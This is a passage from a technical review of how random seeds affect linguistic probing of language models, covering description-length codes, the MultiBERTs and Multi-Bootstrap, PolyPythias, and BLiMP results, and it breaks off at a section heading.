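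The codelength is the sum of the costs of all the blocks:

$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this block-wise code for deep networks. They note that Alice and Bob must make the same random choices, including the starting weights and dropout. A different seed would produce different probes and so a somewhat different codelength.

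This invented example has 16 phrases, four possible labels, and blocks that end at items 2, 4, 8 and 16. The table compares two layers of an encoder. For simplicity, every correct label within a block has the same probability.

| Items | Probe trained on | Layer A: probability | Layer A: bits | Layer B: probability | Layer B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 4.0 |
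| 3–4 | items 1–2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| 5–8 | items 1–4 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 9–16 | items 1–8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | 9.3 | | 12.7 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 32 bits to encode. By the last block, the probes for both layers are equally good, so their accuracy could be identical. Layer B still has the longer code because its probe needed more examples to reach that accuracy. Codelength corresponds to the area under the learning curve, while accuracy reflects only its end point.

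Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time. This requires training ten probes, but their training sets together are only about as large as the full data set. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also uses exponentially growing blocks, because the loss usually falls in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. Most of the improvement comes early, so frequent retraining matters most at the start.

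The online code indirectly includes the bits needed to describe the probe. Voita and Titov estimate the number of these bits as the codelength minus the loss of a probe trained on all the data. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the online code "contains" the description of the trained network, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) has since proved a version of this claim. It shows that the bits left after the subtraction are an upper bound on the description length of the network's weights, measured against the weights that the training algorithm tends to produce.

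### The variational code

With the variational code, Alice sends the probe explicitly. Each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number, and the codelength has one term for the probe and one for the labels:

$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\Vert\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\left[C(\theta)\right]$$

Alice and Bob agree on the distribution $\alpha$ over the probe's weights before training, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The KL divergence measures how far $\beta$ has moved from $\alpha$. $C(\theta)$ is the number of bits needed to send the labels if the probe has weights $\theta$, and the formula averages this number over $\beta$. If a weight can vary without making the predictions worse, Alice can send it with low precision, which takes fewer bits.

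Training minimises both terms together, and Voita and Titov choose an $\alpha$ that favours removing units. On one layer of the language model ELMo, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units kept only 55 and 35 of them for part-of-speech tags. When each word had a randomly chosen tag instead, the probe kept 272 and 260, since it had to memorise the tags word by word.

The online code is easier to implement because it works with an ordinary probe. The variational code requires a Bayesian probe, which Voita and Titov train for 200 passes through the data.

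### Five seeds on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested how the seed affects probes of ELMo, a 2018 recurrent model. Its layer 0 contains word vectors without context, and layers 1 and 2 add context. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and predicted part-of-speech tags on the Penn Treebank, with 950,028 words for training and 56,684 for testing. The table shows the main results, with codelengths in kilobits.

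| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 163 | 173 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 85 | 96 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 103 | 115 |

They then repeated the experiment with seeds 0 to 4. With seed 1, layer 1 had an accuracy of 97.48% and layer 2 had 97.31%, a difference of about 96 test words. With seed 0, layer 2 was ahead by about 57 words, with 97.48% against 97.38%. A researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded that either layer was better.

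The codelengths distinguished the layers. Layer 2's code is about a fifth longer than layer 1's, while its error rate is only about 8% higher. Voita and Titov plot the codelengths for the five seeds and describe them as stable and well separated, but they give no standard deviation. The test supports the claim that the differences between seeds were small compared with the gap between layers. Their broader conclusion, that the seed affects accuracy "but not MDL" (minimum description length), is too strong if taken literally, because different seeds produce probes with different losses.

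Their appendix reports results for ten versions of the probe, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The variational codelength ranged from 82 to 85 kilobits for layer 1 and from 99 to 103 for layer 2. The online codelength varied more, from 87 to 96 for layer 1 and from 107 to 116 for layer 2, but the ranges for the two layers still did not overlap.

Accuracy was also higher for layer 1 in all ten versions, by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The reversal with seed 0 therefore looks like an occasional result of the small gap between the layers, and averaging accuracy over several seeds would probably have ranked layer 1 first as well. Codelength ranked layer 1 first without averaging. Voita and Titov acknowledge that nobody knows the true ranking of the two layers in advance, so the agreement between seeds does not prove that the ranking is correct.

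Codelength had a clearer advantage over accuracy when Voita and Titov compared real tags with random ones. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags always had the longer code. They also computed codelengths for constituent and dependency labels, but tested the effect of random seeds only on parts of speech.

### Why codelength should vary less

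Accuracy depends on which label has the highest probability, so a tiny change in probability can turn a correct answer into a mistake. Suppose there are two possible labels and retraining lowers the probability of the correct one from 0.51 to 0.49. The item is now counted as wrong, but the number of bits needed to encode its label rises only from 0.97 to 1.03. With many borderline items, accuracy can change noticeably between seeds even if the probabilities hardly move.

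Codelength also keeps improving when accuracy is near its ceiling. If the probability of a correct label rises from 0.9 to 0.99, accuracy stays the same but the label's codelength falls from 0.152 to 0.014 bits. This makes the difference between two good layers larger relative to the noise.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) observed this effect in copies of BERT saved at different points in pretraining. They trained linear probes with a variational code on nine tasks. For parts of speech, the F1 score had nearly converged after 10,000 of 2 million pretraining steps, but the codelength kept falling. The F1 score was already above 60% before any pretraining, because a probe can memorise random word vectors if each word always has the same one.

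The online code also uses more data and more training runs than a single accuracy score. In the ELMo experiment, it covered almost 17 times as many words as the test set. If the errors were independent and equally variable, the relative sampling error would be about a quarter as large. Every word after the first block counts as unseen data, because the probe that encodes it has not yet trained on it. The score combines ten probes, so some of their chance differences cancel out, although the last probe alone encodes half of the words.

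Log-loss can make codelength less stable in one respect, because it puts no upper limit on the bits a single mistake can add, while the same mistake lowers the count of correct items by at most one. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, that label adds 10 bits, as much as nearly 700 labels with a probability of 0.99. Overconfident probes can therefore make the codelength jump. *Rissanen Data Analysis* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021), which uses codelength to study data sets instead of encoders, reduces this risk in one experiment by rescaling each model's probabilities on held-out data.

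### Order, data size and probe design

Perez and colleagues list the order of examples, the starting weights and the randomness of training as factors that affect codelength. They treat codelength as a score that needs repeated runs, reporting its mean and standard error over five seeds.

The order matters most in the early blocks. If the first few phrases in a shuffled data set are all noun phrases, the first probe may give every other label a very low probability, and the next prepositional phrase then takes many bits to encode. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that random shuffling adds variance to the codelength without changing its expected value. They recommend using the same order for every model in a comparison, or averaging over several orders.

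Small data sets make this worse, because the early blocks make up a larger share of the total. They can also change the ranking systematically. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, repeated the ELMo part-of-speech experiment with different amounts of data, averaging over four samples and sets of starting weights. With 461 examples, layer 0's code was the shortest, 12% shorter than layer 1's, and the codes for layers 1 and 2 were within 1% of each other. With 474,838 examples, layer 1's code was the shortest, layer 2's was 24% longer, and layer 0's was 76% longer.

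Running more seeds would not resolve this reversal, because context-free vectors are easier to learn from at first, while vectors with context allow better predictions in the end. Codelength measures how well a probe learns from a particular number of examples, so two codelengths are comparable only if they are computed on the same number of examples.

Whitney and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on the size of the data set. The researcher sets a target loss $\varepsilon$, and the surplus description length adds up only the loss above it:

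$$\mathrm{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\left[L(i) - \varepsilon\right]_+$$

$L(i)$ is the expected loss of a probe trained on $i$ examples, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. Once the loss stays below the target, more data adds nothing to the sum. With a target of 0.1 and the large data set, the surplus for layer 2 was more than two and a half times that of layer 1. With 461 examples, no layer reached the target, so the method gave only lower bounds and did not pick a best layer prematurely.

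Donoway and colleagues adapted the idea to language model fine-tuning. They multiply the final model's test loss by the number of training examples and subtract the result from the online codelength. This removes the need to choose a target, but it also multiplies any sampling error in the test loss.

Codelength also depends on the probe's design. Across Voita and Titov's ten versions of the probe, the online codelength of random tags on layer 2 ranged from 696 to 1,016 kilobits, mostly because small probes memorised the tags poorly. Perez and colleagues limit this dependence by training $M$ different kinds of model. For each block, Alice uses the one that gives the shortest code and sends $\log_2 M$ extra bits to identify it.

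Even the way a probe trains on each new block can change the result. Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, tested training methods on image classification. For a given amount of computation, updating one network continuously while replaying old examples compared favourably with retraining from scratch after each block. Their codes were much shorter than those in earlier work on the same data sets, so two studies can report different codelengths only because one trained its networks better.

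Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, go further and choose a separate probe for each encoder. Their score is the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the weights a type of probe could have before training. They describe it as closely related to description length. Different encoders did best with different probes, so using a single fixed probe can put some encoders at a disadvantage.

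### Later tests and uses

Several later papers rely on Voita and Titov's result without repeating the seed test. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021), for example, cites codelength's greater stability as a reason to use it to compare the layers of BERT-like models. These papers show that other researchers accepted the claim, but they add no independent evidence for it.

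*The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) reported a less favourable result. It measured online codelengths for constituent labels on versions of CoVe, an encoder trained for translation, that differed in how well they did on that training task. Better models had shorter codes overall, but codelength levelled off between losses of 1.9 and 2.5 and did not distinguish models in that range. The ordinary probe score also levelled off, but over a narrower range.

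The paper also notes that the code needs labels from a fixed set. The code cannot be applied directly to Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which predicts distances. A researcher who wants codelengths for dependencies has to turn the task into classification, for instance by labelling given pairs of words.

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) raises a more basic objection by questioning what a difference in codelength between two encoders means. The minimum description length principle is a method for choosing between models of the same data. In probing, the type of probe is fixed and each encoder supplies its own vectors, so a researcher is comparing two data sets under one type of model.

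The approach of Perez and colleagues suggests a way to compare two encoders. Alice sends the same labels in both cases, and only the information Bob already has differs. The difference in codelength is then how many fewer bits Alice needs with one encoder's vectors than with the other's, for a given probe and amount of data. This difference is meaningful, but it depends on the probe as well as the encoders.

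Researchers still report codelength, but in incompatible ways. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform codelength by the online codelength, as Voita and Titov do, so higher compression is better. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) defines compression as the inverse, so a lower value is better. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compare the codelength with that of a randomly initialised model, and *PolyPythias* (2025) uses a similar ratio to compare pretraining seeds.

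For current language models, most of the available evidence about probe seeds still concerns accuracy. Lu and colleagues reported only accuracy in their three-seed check. Codelength might not have helped much there, because the labels of their 48 sentences take only 48 bits to encode without a probe, so a few confident mistakes in the early blocks could outweigh a real difference between two layers.

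### Fragility as a complementary metric

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* proposes another way to compare probes that are all close to the ceiling. A researcher trains a linear probe as usual, then adds random noise to the test vectors and raises the noise level until accuracy falls below 60%. For the probe $f_\ell$ on layer $\ell$, the critical noise is

$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma \in \mathcal{S} : A(f_\ell,\, h_\ell + \varepsilon) < 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

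$A$ is the accuracy and $\mathcal{S}$ is a list of noise levels, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10. The probe tolerates more noise if the vectors of the two classes lie far apart. A low critical noise means the encoding is fragile. The method reuses an existing probe, so it needs no extra training.

The main experiment used 37 checkpoints from the early pretraining of OLMo-2 1B, an open language model. The probe distinguished sentences with a morally loaded verb, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, its average accuracy rose only from 0.942 to 0.953, while the critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7.

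Much of this change was due to the size of the numbers in the vectors. The same amount of noise has less effect on large numbers than on small ones. When the vectors of each layer and checkpoint were rescaled to a common size, the critical noise stayed roughly level, at 13.8 and then 15.0. The paper therefore recommends rescaling for comparisons between layers, but describes raw values as safe within a single layer, even across checkpoints. Its results cast doubt on using raw values across checkpoints, because rescaling also removed the trend over training.

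The seed check used a harder moral probe, in which the context determines the label, and ran it with four seeds, each with its own split into training and test data. Average critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, with standard deviations of 0.84 and 0.28. This met the preset requirement of a drop of at least 1.0 that also exceeded both standard deviations. The drop was repeatable across seeds. After rescaling, however, critical noise no longer declined during training, so the drop mostly reflected the size of the vectors.

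Fragility also varied more between seeds than accuracy did. Fragility's standard deviation was 18% of its mean at step 7,000, while the same probe's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4% at step 36,000. The spacing of the noise levels may contribute to this, because each level is about three times the previous one. If a layer's accuracy is close to 60%, a small change in accuracy can triple the layer's critical noise or cut it to a third.

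The strongest evidence for the metric comes from fine-tuning OLMo-2 1B on three collections of text. The probe's accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 for all three, but the rescaled critical noise was 1.37 for repeated moral statements, 1.75 for moral stories and 1.87 for general text. The 95% interval for the difference between the statements and the stories, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excludes zero, and the paper did not repeat the fine-tuning over several seeds. It also trained a syntax probe to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but measured only its accuracy, which levelled off at 0.77.

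## How retraining the language model changes the result

Zhou and Srikumar's ten runs and Voita and Titov's five all kept the encoder fixed. A new pretraining seed changes the encoder itself, so the probe receives different vectors for the same sentences. Two encoders trained with the same code on the same text can do equally well on ordinary tasks and still give different probe scores, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

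### Equal task scores, different diagnostics

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) pretrained BERT-base and BERT-large five times each, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned every model on three standard language-understanding tasks. The five BERT-base models averaged 91.2% on sentiment (standard deviation 0.3 points), 92.1% on deciding whether a sentence answers a question (0.2 points), and 71.3% on deciding whether one sentence implies another (1.2 points). The models looked almost interchangeable on these tasks.

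The same models differed much more on diagnostic tests of stereotypes. One of these tests, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its counterpart, so 50% means no preference. For stereotypes about race, the five BERT-base models averaged 54.4% with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. For religion, they averaged 68.9% with a standard deviation of 8.0 points.

The race category has 516 sentence pairs. If the models had the same overall preference and differed only by chance on individual pairs, the standard deviation should be at most about 2.2 points. The observed figure is more than twice that, so the models probably differ in how strongly they prefer the stereotype. The spread was smaller on StereoSet, a larger test of the same kind, where the standard deviation for race was 1.1 points, which chance alone could explain.

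These diagnostics measured stereotypes, not syntax, so their spread doesn't show how much a syntactic probe would vary. But none of them trains a classifier, so they isolate the effect of the pretraining seed. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use the model's own probabilities, and SEAT compares the directions of sentence vectors. On SEAT, some associations were positive with one pretraining seed and negative with another. Aribandi and colleagues recommend that practitioners limit their conclusions to the checkpoint (saved set of model weights) they tested.

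### Why the vectors can differ

The pretraining loss depends only on how well a model predicts words, so it doesn't directly constrain the vectors inside the model as long as later layers can turn them into good predictions. Many sets of weights predict words about equally well, and the seed determines which one a run reaches.

Some differences between two encoders make no difference to a linear probe. Suppose the first encoder's vector for a word is always $x$ and the second encoder's is $Mx$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. Then, for any probe weights $w$,

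$$w^T x = \left(M^{-T}w\right)^T (Mx)$$

A probe with weights $w$ on the first encoder and a probe with weights $M^{-T}w$ on the second make identical predictions, so the best possible score is the same for both encoders. A penalty on large weights can break this equivalence, but not if $M$ only reorders or rotates the coordinates, because the weights then keep their overall size.

Non-linear differences between encoders can change the score. Suppose one encoder marks subjects by making a certain number positive, and another marks them by giving two numbers the same sign. A later layer with hidden units could use either, but a linear probe can recover only the first. The score can also change because one encoder stores less grammatical information, or stores it in a different layer from the one the researcher probes.

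### Twenty-five copies of BERT

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 BERT-base models that differ only in their pretraining seed. Each took about 4.5 days to train on 16 Google TPU chips. For five of the models, the release also includes 28 checkpoints from earlier in training.

The paper distinguishes between an artifact, meaning one particular set of trained weights, and the procedure that produced it. Probing a single checkpoint supports a claim about that artifact, which is enough when, for example, a company wants to understand the model it has deployed. But the claim that "BERT encodes constituency" usually means that this architecture learns constituency from this kind of text. That is a claim about the procedure, and one checkpoint cannot show how much of the result is due to chance.

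Much of the early probing literature relies on the original BERT checkpoint, which is not typical of the 25 reproductions. It did better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. These differences may come partly from the training setup, since the reproductions were trained for twice as many steps and used longer sequences throughout.

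Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, trained an invertible neural network to turn the sentence vectors of one of the 25 models into those of another. An invertible mapping loses no information, but it can be non-linear, so a linear probe can still score differently on two models that correspond in this way. They report that the models' shallower layers are generally more alike than their deeper ones, and their attention weights more alike than their vectors. If the same is true of syntax, a probe's scores should vary more between pretraining seeds on a late layer than on an early one.

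The evidence for syntax is indirect because Ren and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, which removes most of the information about individual words. Their method recovered a known non-linear mapping far more accurately than four linear methods did, but this test favored it because the researchers had generated the mapping with the same kind of invertible network that the method uses.

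Sellam and colleagues found that the pretraining seed had a large effect on results on HANS, a test that depends on syntax. HANS contains sentence pairs in which shared words suggest an implication that the grammar rules out. For example, "The lawyer near the judge slept" contains the words "the judge slept" but does not imply that the judge slept. They fine-tuned each of the 25 models five times on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs. On ordinary MNLI pairs, two fine-tuned models gave the same answer 93.6% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 90.1% if they did not. On the HANS pairs without an implication, agreement was 88.3% with a shared seed and 81.9% without one, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

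### Separating encoder variance from probe variance

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so the HANS results do not show what a probe would find in the pretrained vectors. Another experiment on the MultiBERTs comes closer to showing this. Sellam and colleagues froze each of the 25 encoders and trained a two-layer network to decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun phrase, which is effectively edge probing. They trained five such probes on each encoder, so one can estimate how much of the variation comes from the encoder and how much from the probe.

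The test set, Winogender, has 720 template-based sentences that pair 60 occupations with male, female or neutral pronouns. Average accuracy was 62.6%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. The researchers also measured gender bias as the correlation between the probe's preferences for each occupation and the share of women in that occupation. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed. Probes with similar accuracy could therefore make very different kinds of mistakes.

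A simple model separates the two sources of variation. The score of probe $p$ on encoder $e$ is

$$y_{ep} = \mu + a_e + b_{ep}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score over all possible encoders and probes, $a_e$ is the deviation due to the encoder, and $b_{ep}$ is the further deviation due to the probe seed. Let $\sigma_E^2$ be the variance of $a_e$ and $\sigma_P^2$ the variance of $b_{ep}$. If a study trains $P$ probes on each of $E$ encoders and averages all the scores, the variance of the average is

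$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_E^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{E \times P}$$

All the probes on one encoder share the same $a_e$, so training more of them cannot average it out. Only more encoders can.

The published figures for gender bias are enough to calculate both variances. The average of five probes had a standard deviation of 0.11 across encoders, so $\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_P^2/5$ is about 0.0121. The averages of random sets of five runs, drawn regardless of encoder, had a standard deviation of 0.05, so $(\sigma_E^2 + \sigma_P^2)/5$ is about 0.0025. Together, these give standard deviations of about 0.11 for the encoder and 0.02 for the probe. Because the published figures are rounded to two decimals, the probe's could be as high as 0.07, but the encoder's must be at least 0.10. The encoder therefore accounts for at least about two thirds of the variance.

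A follow-up with 25 probes on each of five encoders confirmed that the encoders differed, with an average correlation of 0.37 for one and 0.57 for another. These correlations measure gender bias, however, and no comparable figures separate the variance between encoders from the variance between probes for constituency or dependency parsing.

The formula shows how to divide a study's runs. Suppose the encoder's standard deviation is 1.0 points, the probe's is 0.5, and the researcher can train 25 probes.

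| Encoders × probes on each | Encoder term | Probe term | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 25 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| 25 × 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

The probe term is the same in every row because the total number of probes is the same. A study of a single encoder would underestimate its own error, because its 25 scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which suggests a standard error of 0.10, a tenth of the true figure. That estimate would be correct for the one checkpoint but too small for the training procedure that produced it.

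With five encoders, even an unlimited number of probes on each would lower the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.45. If the encoders already exist, as the MultiBERTs do, each additional run is best used on an encoder that hasn't been probed yet. A study needs at least two probes per encoder only to estimate the two variances separately.

### The Multi-Bootstrap, step by step

The formula leaves out the error that comes from a limited test set. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap to include it. Like other bootstrap methods, it estimates how much a result would change in a new study by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data of the existing one. It works as follows:

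1. Put the results in a table with one row per test item and one column per encoder. If an encoder has several probes, average over them.
2. Draw encoders at random until there are as many as in the original table. The draws are with replacement, so some encoders appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Draw test items in the same way, and use the same items for every encoder.
4. Compute the score of each drawn encoder on the drawn items, and average these scores.
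5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. The paper uses 1,000 repetitions.

In this invented example, 1 means that the probe labelled a phrase correctly.

| Phrase | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The encoders score 75%, 50% and 75%, an average of 67%. Suppose the first repetition draws encoders A, B and B, and phrases 2, 2, 3 and 4. Encoder A gets three of the four right and encoder B gets one, so the average of the three drawn encoders is (75 + 25 + 25)/3, or 42%. Other draws give other averages, and their spread around 67% estimates the uncertainty of the original result.

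To compare two conditions, a researcher computes the difference between them in every repetition. If both conditions use the same encoders, the design is paired, and each repetition draws the same encoders and items for both. An encoder that does unusually well in both conditions therefore has little effect on the difference. If the conditions use separately trained encoders, the design is unpaired, and each repetition draws encoders independently for each condition but uses the same items for both. The p-value for an improvement is the share of repetitions in which the difference is negative.

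The paper applied both designs to a method for reducing gender bias by continuing pretraining on text with some pronouns swapped. In the paired comparison, the method lowered the bias correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). The researchers also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. Their bias correlation averaged 0.19, but an unpaired comparison with the first method gave p = 0.13, so the further reduction could easily be due to chance.

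The same comparison shows why it matters to draw both new encoders and new occupations. The p-value was 0.005 when the researchers drew only new encoders and kept the 60 occupations fixed, and 0.053 when they drew only new occupations. Researchers who varied only the encoders would have reported a clear improvement that the full procedure did not support.

For a syntactic probe, the procedure should draw whole sentences instead of single words or phrases, because errors within a sentence are often related. Sellam and colleagues did something similar for the bias score when they drew occupations instead of individual sentences. Their proof covers scores that are averages over test items, such as accuracy. They expect the method to work for many other scores, which would probably include F1, but they did not prove it.

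The proof also assumes large numbers of both encoders and items. With three encoders, the procedure can draw only ten different combinations, and it underestimates the variance between encoders by a third on average, compared with only 4% for 25 encoders.

### The dispute over BERT's layers

In 2019, Tenney, Das and Pavlick argued for what became one of the best-known claims about BERT, that its layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah concluded the same year that BERT stores surface facts in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined both results in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022) and found the evidence inconclusive.

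Jawahar and colleagues trained probes for ten tasks on each of BERT-base's 12 layers. The table lists the highest-scoring layer for each task.

| Type of task | Best layer |
|---|---|
| Surface | sentence length 3, which word occurs 4 |
| Syntactic | tree depth 6, top constituents 7, swapped neighbouring words 9 |
| Semantic | subject number 6, object number 7, tense 9, swapped clauses 9, replaced word 12 |

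Niu and colleagues measured the order with Kendall's τ, which compares tasks two at a time. It is 1 if every pair is in the expected order and 0 if there is no overall tendency. For all ten tasks, τ was 0.60. Without the two surface tasks, it fell to 0.27, because the semantic task has the higher layer in only eight of the table's 15 pairings of a syntactic task with a semantic one. The syntactic task is higher in three, and four are ties. The labels are also debatable, since subject number and tense could just as well count as syntax.

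Differences between layers can also be very small. For tense, layers 6 and 11 differed by 0.3 points, so another probe seed might have ranked them differently.

The order of tasks that Tenney, Das and Pavlick found could reflect how widely information is spread across layers instead of where it is. They measured how much a probe's score improved as it gained access to each further layer, then used these improvements to compute an average layer for each task. The averages correlated with the expected pipeline order at 0.93. But Niu and colleagues point out that the improvements for the most semantic tasks were spread over many layers. A task that improves evenly across all 24 layers of BERT-large has an average near the middle, even though it has no particular location, while a task that improves mostly in the first few layers has a low average. The largest improvement for every task came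 in the first four layers.

Niu and colleagues then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give each layer and each word in a sentence. They trained it with 20 seeds on each of the ten tasks and recorded 30 rounds of training per seed. Using the best-performing layer in each recorded round, they found a τ of 0.50 across all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface tasks. Surface information again came first, but syntax and meaning were hard to separate.

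Runs also differed in how they weighted the layers. On the task with swapped neighbouring words, the layer with the most weight varied across test sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers for one seed and 0.78 for another. In one run on a different task, the weights settled only after about 15 rounds, so the amount of training can also affect which layer seems most important.

The 600 recorded rounds per task provide less evidence than 600 independent rounds would, because each run contributes 30 closely related rounds. More importantly, all 20 seeds are probe seeds on a single BERT-base checkpoint. The results show that the apparent layer order can depend on how the probe trains, but they don't show whether another BERT would have a different order. Testing that would require repeating the analysis on several of the MultiBERTs.

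### Fifty pretraining runs of Pythia

*PolyPythias* extends this kind of study to decoder-only models, the type used in most current chatbots. It covers five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten pretraining seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run.

The researchers trained linear probes with a variational code on seven tasks, including dependency labelling and part-of-speech tagging but not constituency. Each probe used a learned mix of all the layers, so it could adapt if a new seed moved information between layers. The probes' F1 scores and codelengths changed in similar ways during training across seeds. They began to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and were close to their final values by about 10,000. For syntactic tasks, the final codelength relative to an untrained model was also similar across model sizes.

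This is the most direct evidence that dependency probes can be stable across pretraining seeds, although it comes from small models. The paper also reports correlations of 0.98 for codelength and 0.99 for F1, but these compare model sizes, not seeds. They combine all seven tasks and all stages of training, so the early improvement that every model shows raises the correlations.

Models with similar average scores still differed in their answers. The researchers compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the same-size model trained with seed 0. By the end of training, Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.5.

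Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both with 410 million parameters (seeds 3 and 4). Their final accuracy on at least one of four benchmark tasks was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size, and their training loss spiked. In a statistical model of the weights, both runs also returned to earlier stages of training, which no other run did. The linguistic probes were not used to identify these outliers, so it is unclear whether the probes would have revealed them. Still, a researcher who picked one of the ten largest models at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier.

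Few studies can repeat pretraining for larger models. *PolyPythias* mentions an earlier set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, but their developers did not release the checkpoints.

### An effect on grammar that changed sign

An experiment with 3-billion-parameter models shows that a conclusion about grammar can depend on the pretraining seed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) studied models that train briefly on artificial sequences of brackets before training on ordinary text. Earlier work had found that this saves training data and attributed the benefit to grammar, because matching brackets might prepare a model for the nested structure of sentences.

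The researchers tested this explanation with BLiMP, a behavioural test that uses pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and no probe. They trained models on one mixture of text, with and without the bracket phase, using three seeds. The effects in the table are differences in percentage points.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP score without brackets | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 0.5 |
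| Effect of brackets on BLiMP | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| Effect of brackets on ten other benchmarks | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 | +1.8 | 0.1 |

If the researchers had used only the first seed, they might have concluded that brackets slightly harm grammar, and if they had used only the third, they might have concluded that brackets help. The BLiMP scores of the models without brackets differed by up to 1.6 points between seeds, which is more than the effect of brackets with any seed. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the effect on BLiMP is about −1.3 to +1.8 points, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. The benefit on the other benchmarks was almost the same with every seed.

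Each figure is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training, because the choice of checkpoint also mattered. The researchers compared this average with the last checkpoint alone for 12 combinations of model size and training text. The effect on BLiMP changed sign in six of them, but the effect on the other benchmarks never did.

Some effects within BLiMP were more consistent across seeds than the effect on the overall score. BLiMP has 12 groups of grammatical phenomena, and in eight of them the effect had the same sign with all three seeds. If the signs were random, about three groups would do so. Agreement between words like "herself" and the noun they refer to improved by 2.9, 7.9 and 4.7 points, while scores on ellipsis fell by 2.3, 1.9 and 1.3. Quantifiers were much less consistent, with effects of −8.7, +3.9 and −0.3. The overall effect was close to zero partly because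 gains in some groups cancelled losses in others, so a large change in a single group could reverse the overall sign.

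## Why constituency probes can vary widely

Few papers report how much a constituency probe's score changes between runs. *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (Samuel, Kutuzov and colleagues, 2023) used edge probing on BERT-like models but left out constituents because the results "suffered from large variation". It doesn't report how large the variation was.

The few published figures show less variation than this remark suggests. Zhou and colleagues' constituent score on BERT had a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5 points over five seeds, depending on how one reads the published figure. Arps and colleagues reconstructed constituency trees from RoBERTa twice, and the two sets of trees agreed at 96.3 F1. If both sets contain about the same number of phrases, their scores against the correct trees can differ by at most 3.7 points. The real difference is probably much smaller,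 because some changes between the two runs correct errors and others introduce them.

A wide spread is therefore possible but not inevitable. No published experiment seems to have isolated its cause, so most explanations combine a related experiment with an inference about seeds.

### Pooling a phrase into one vector

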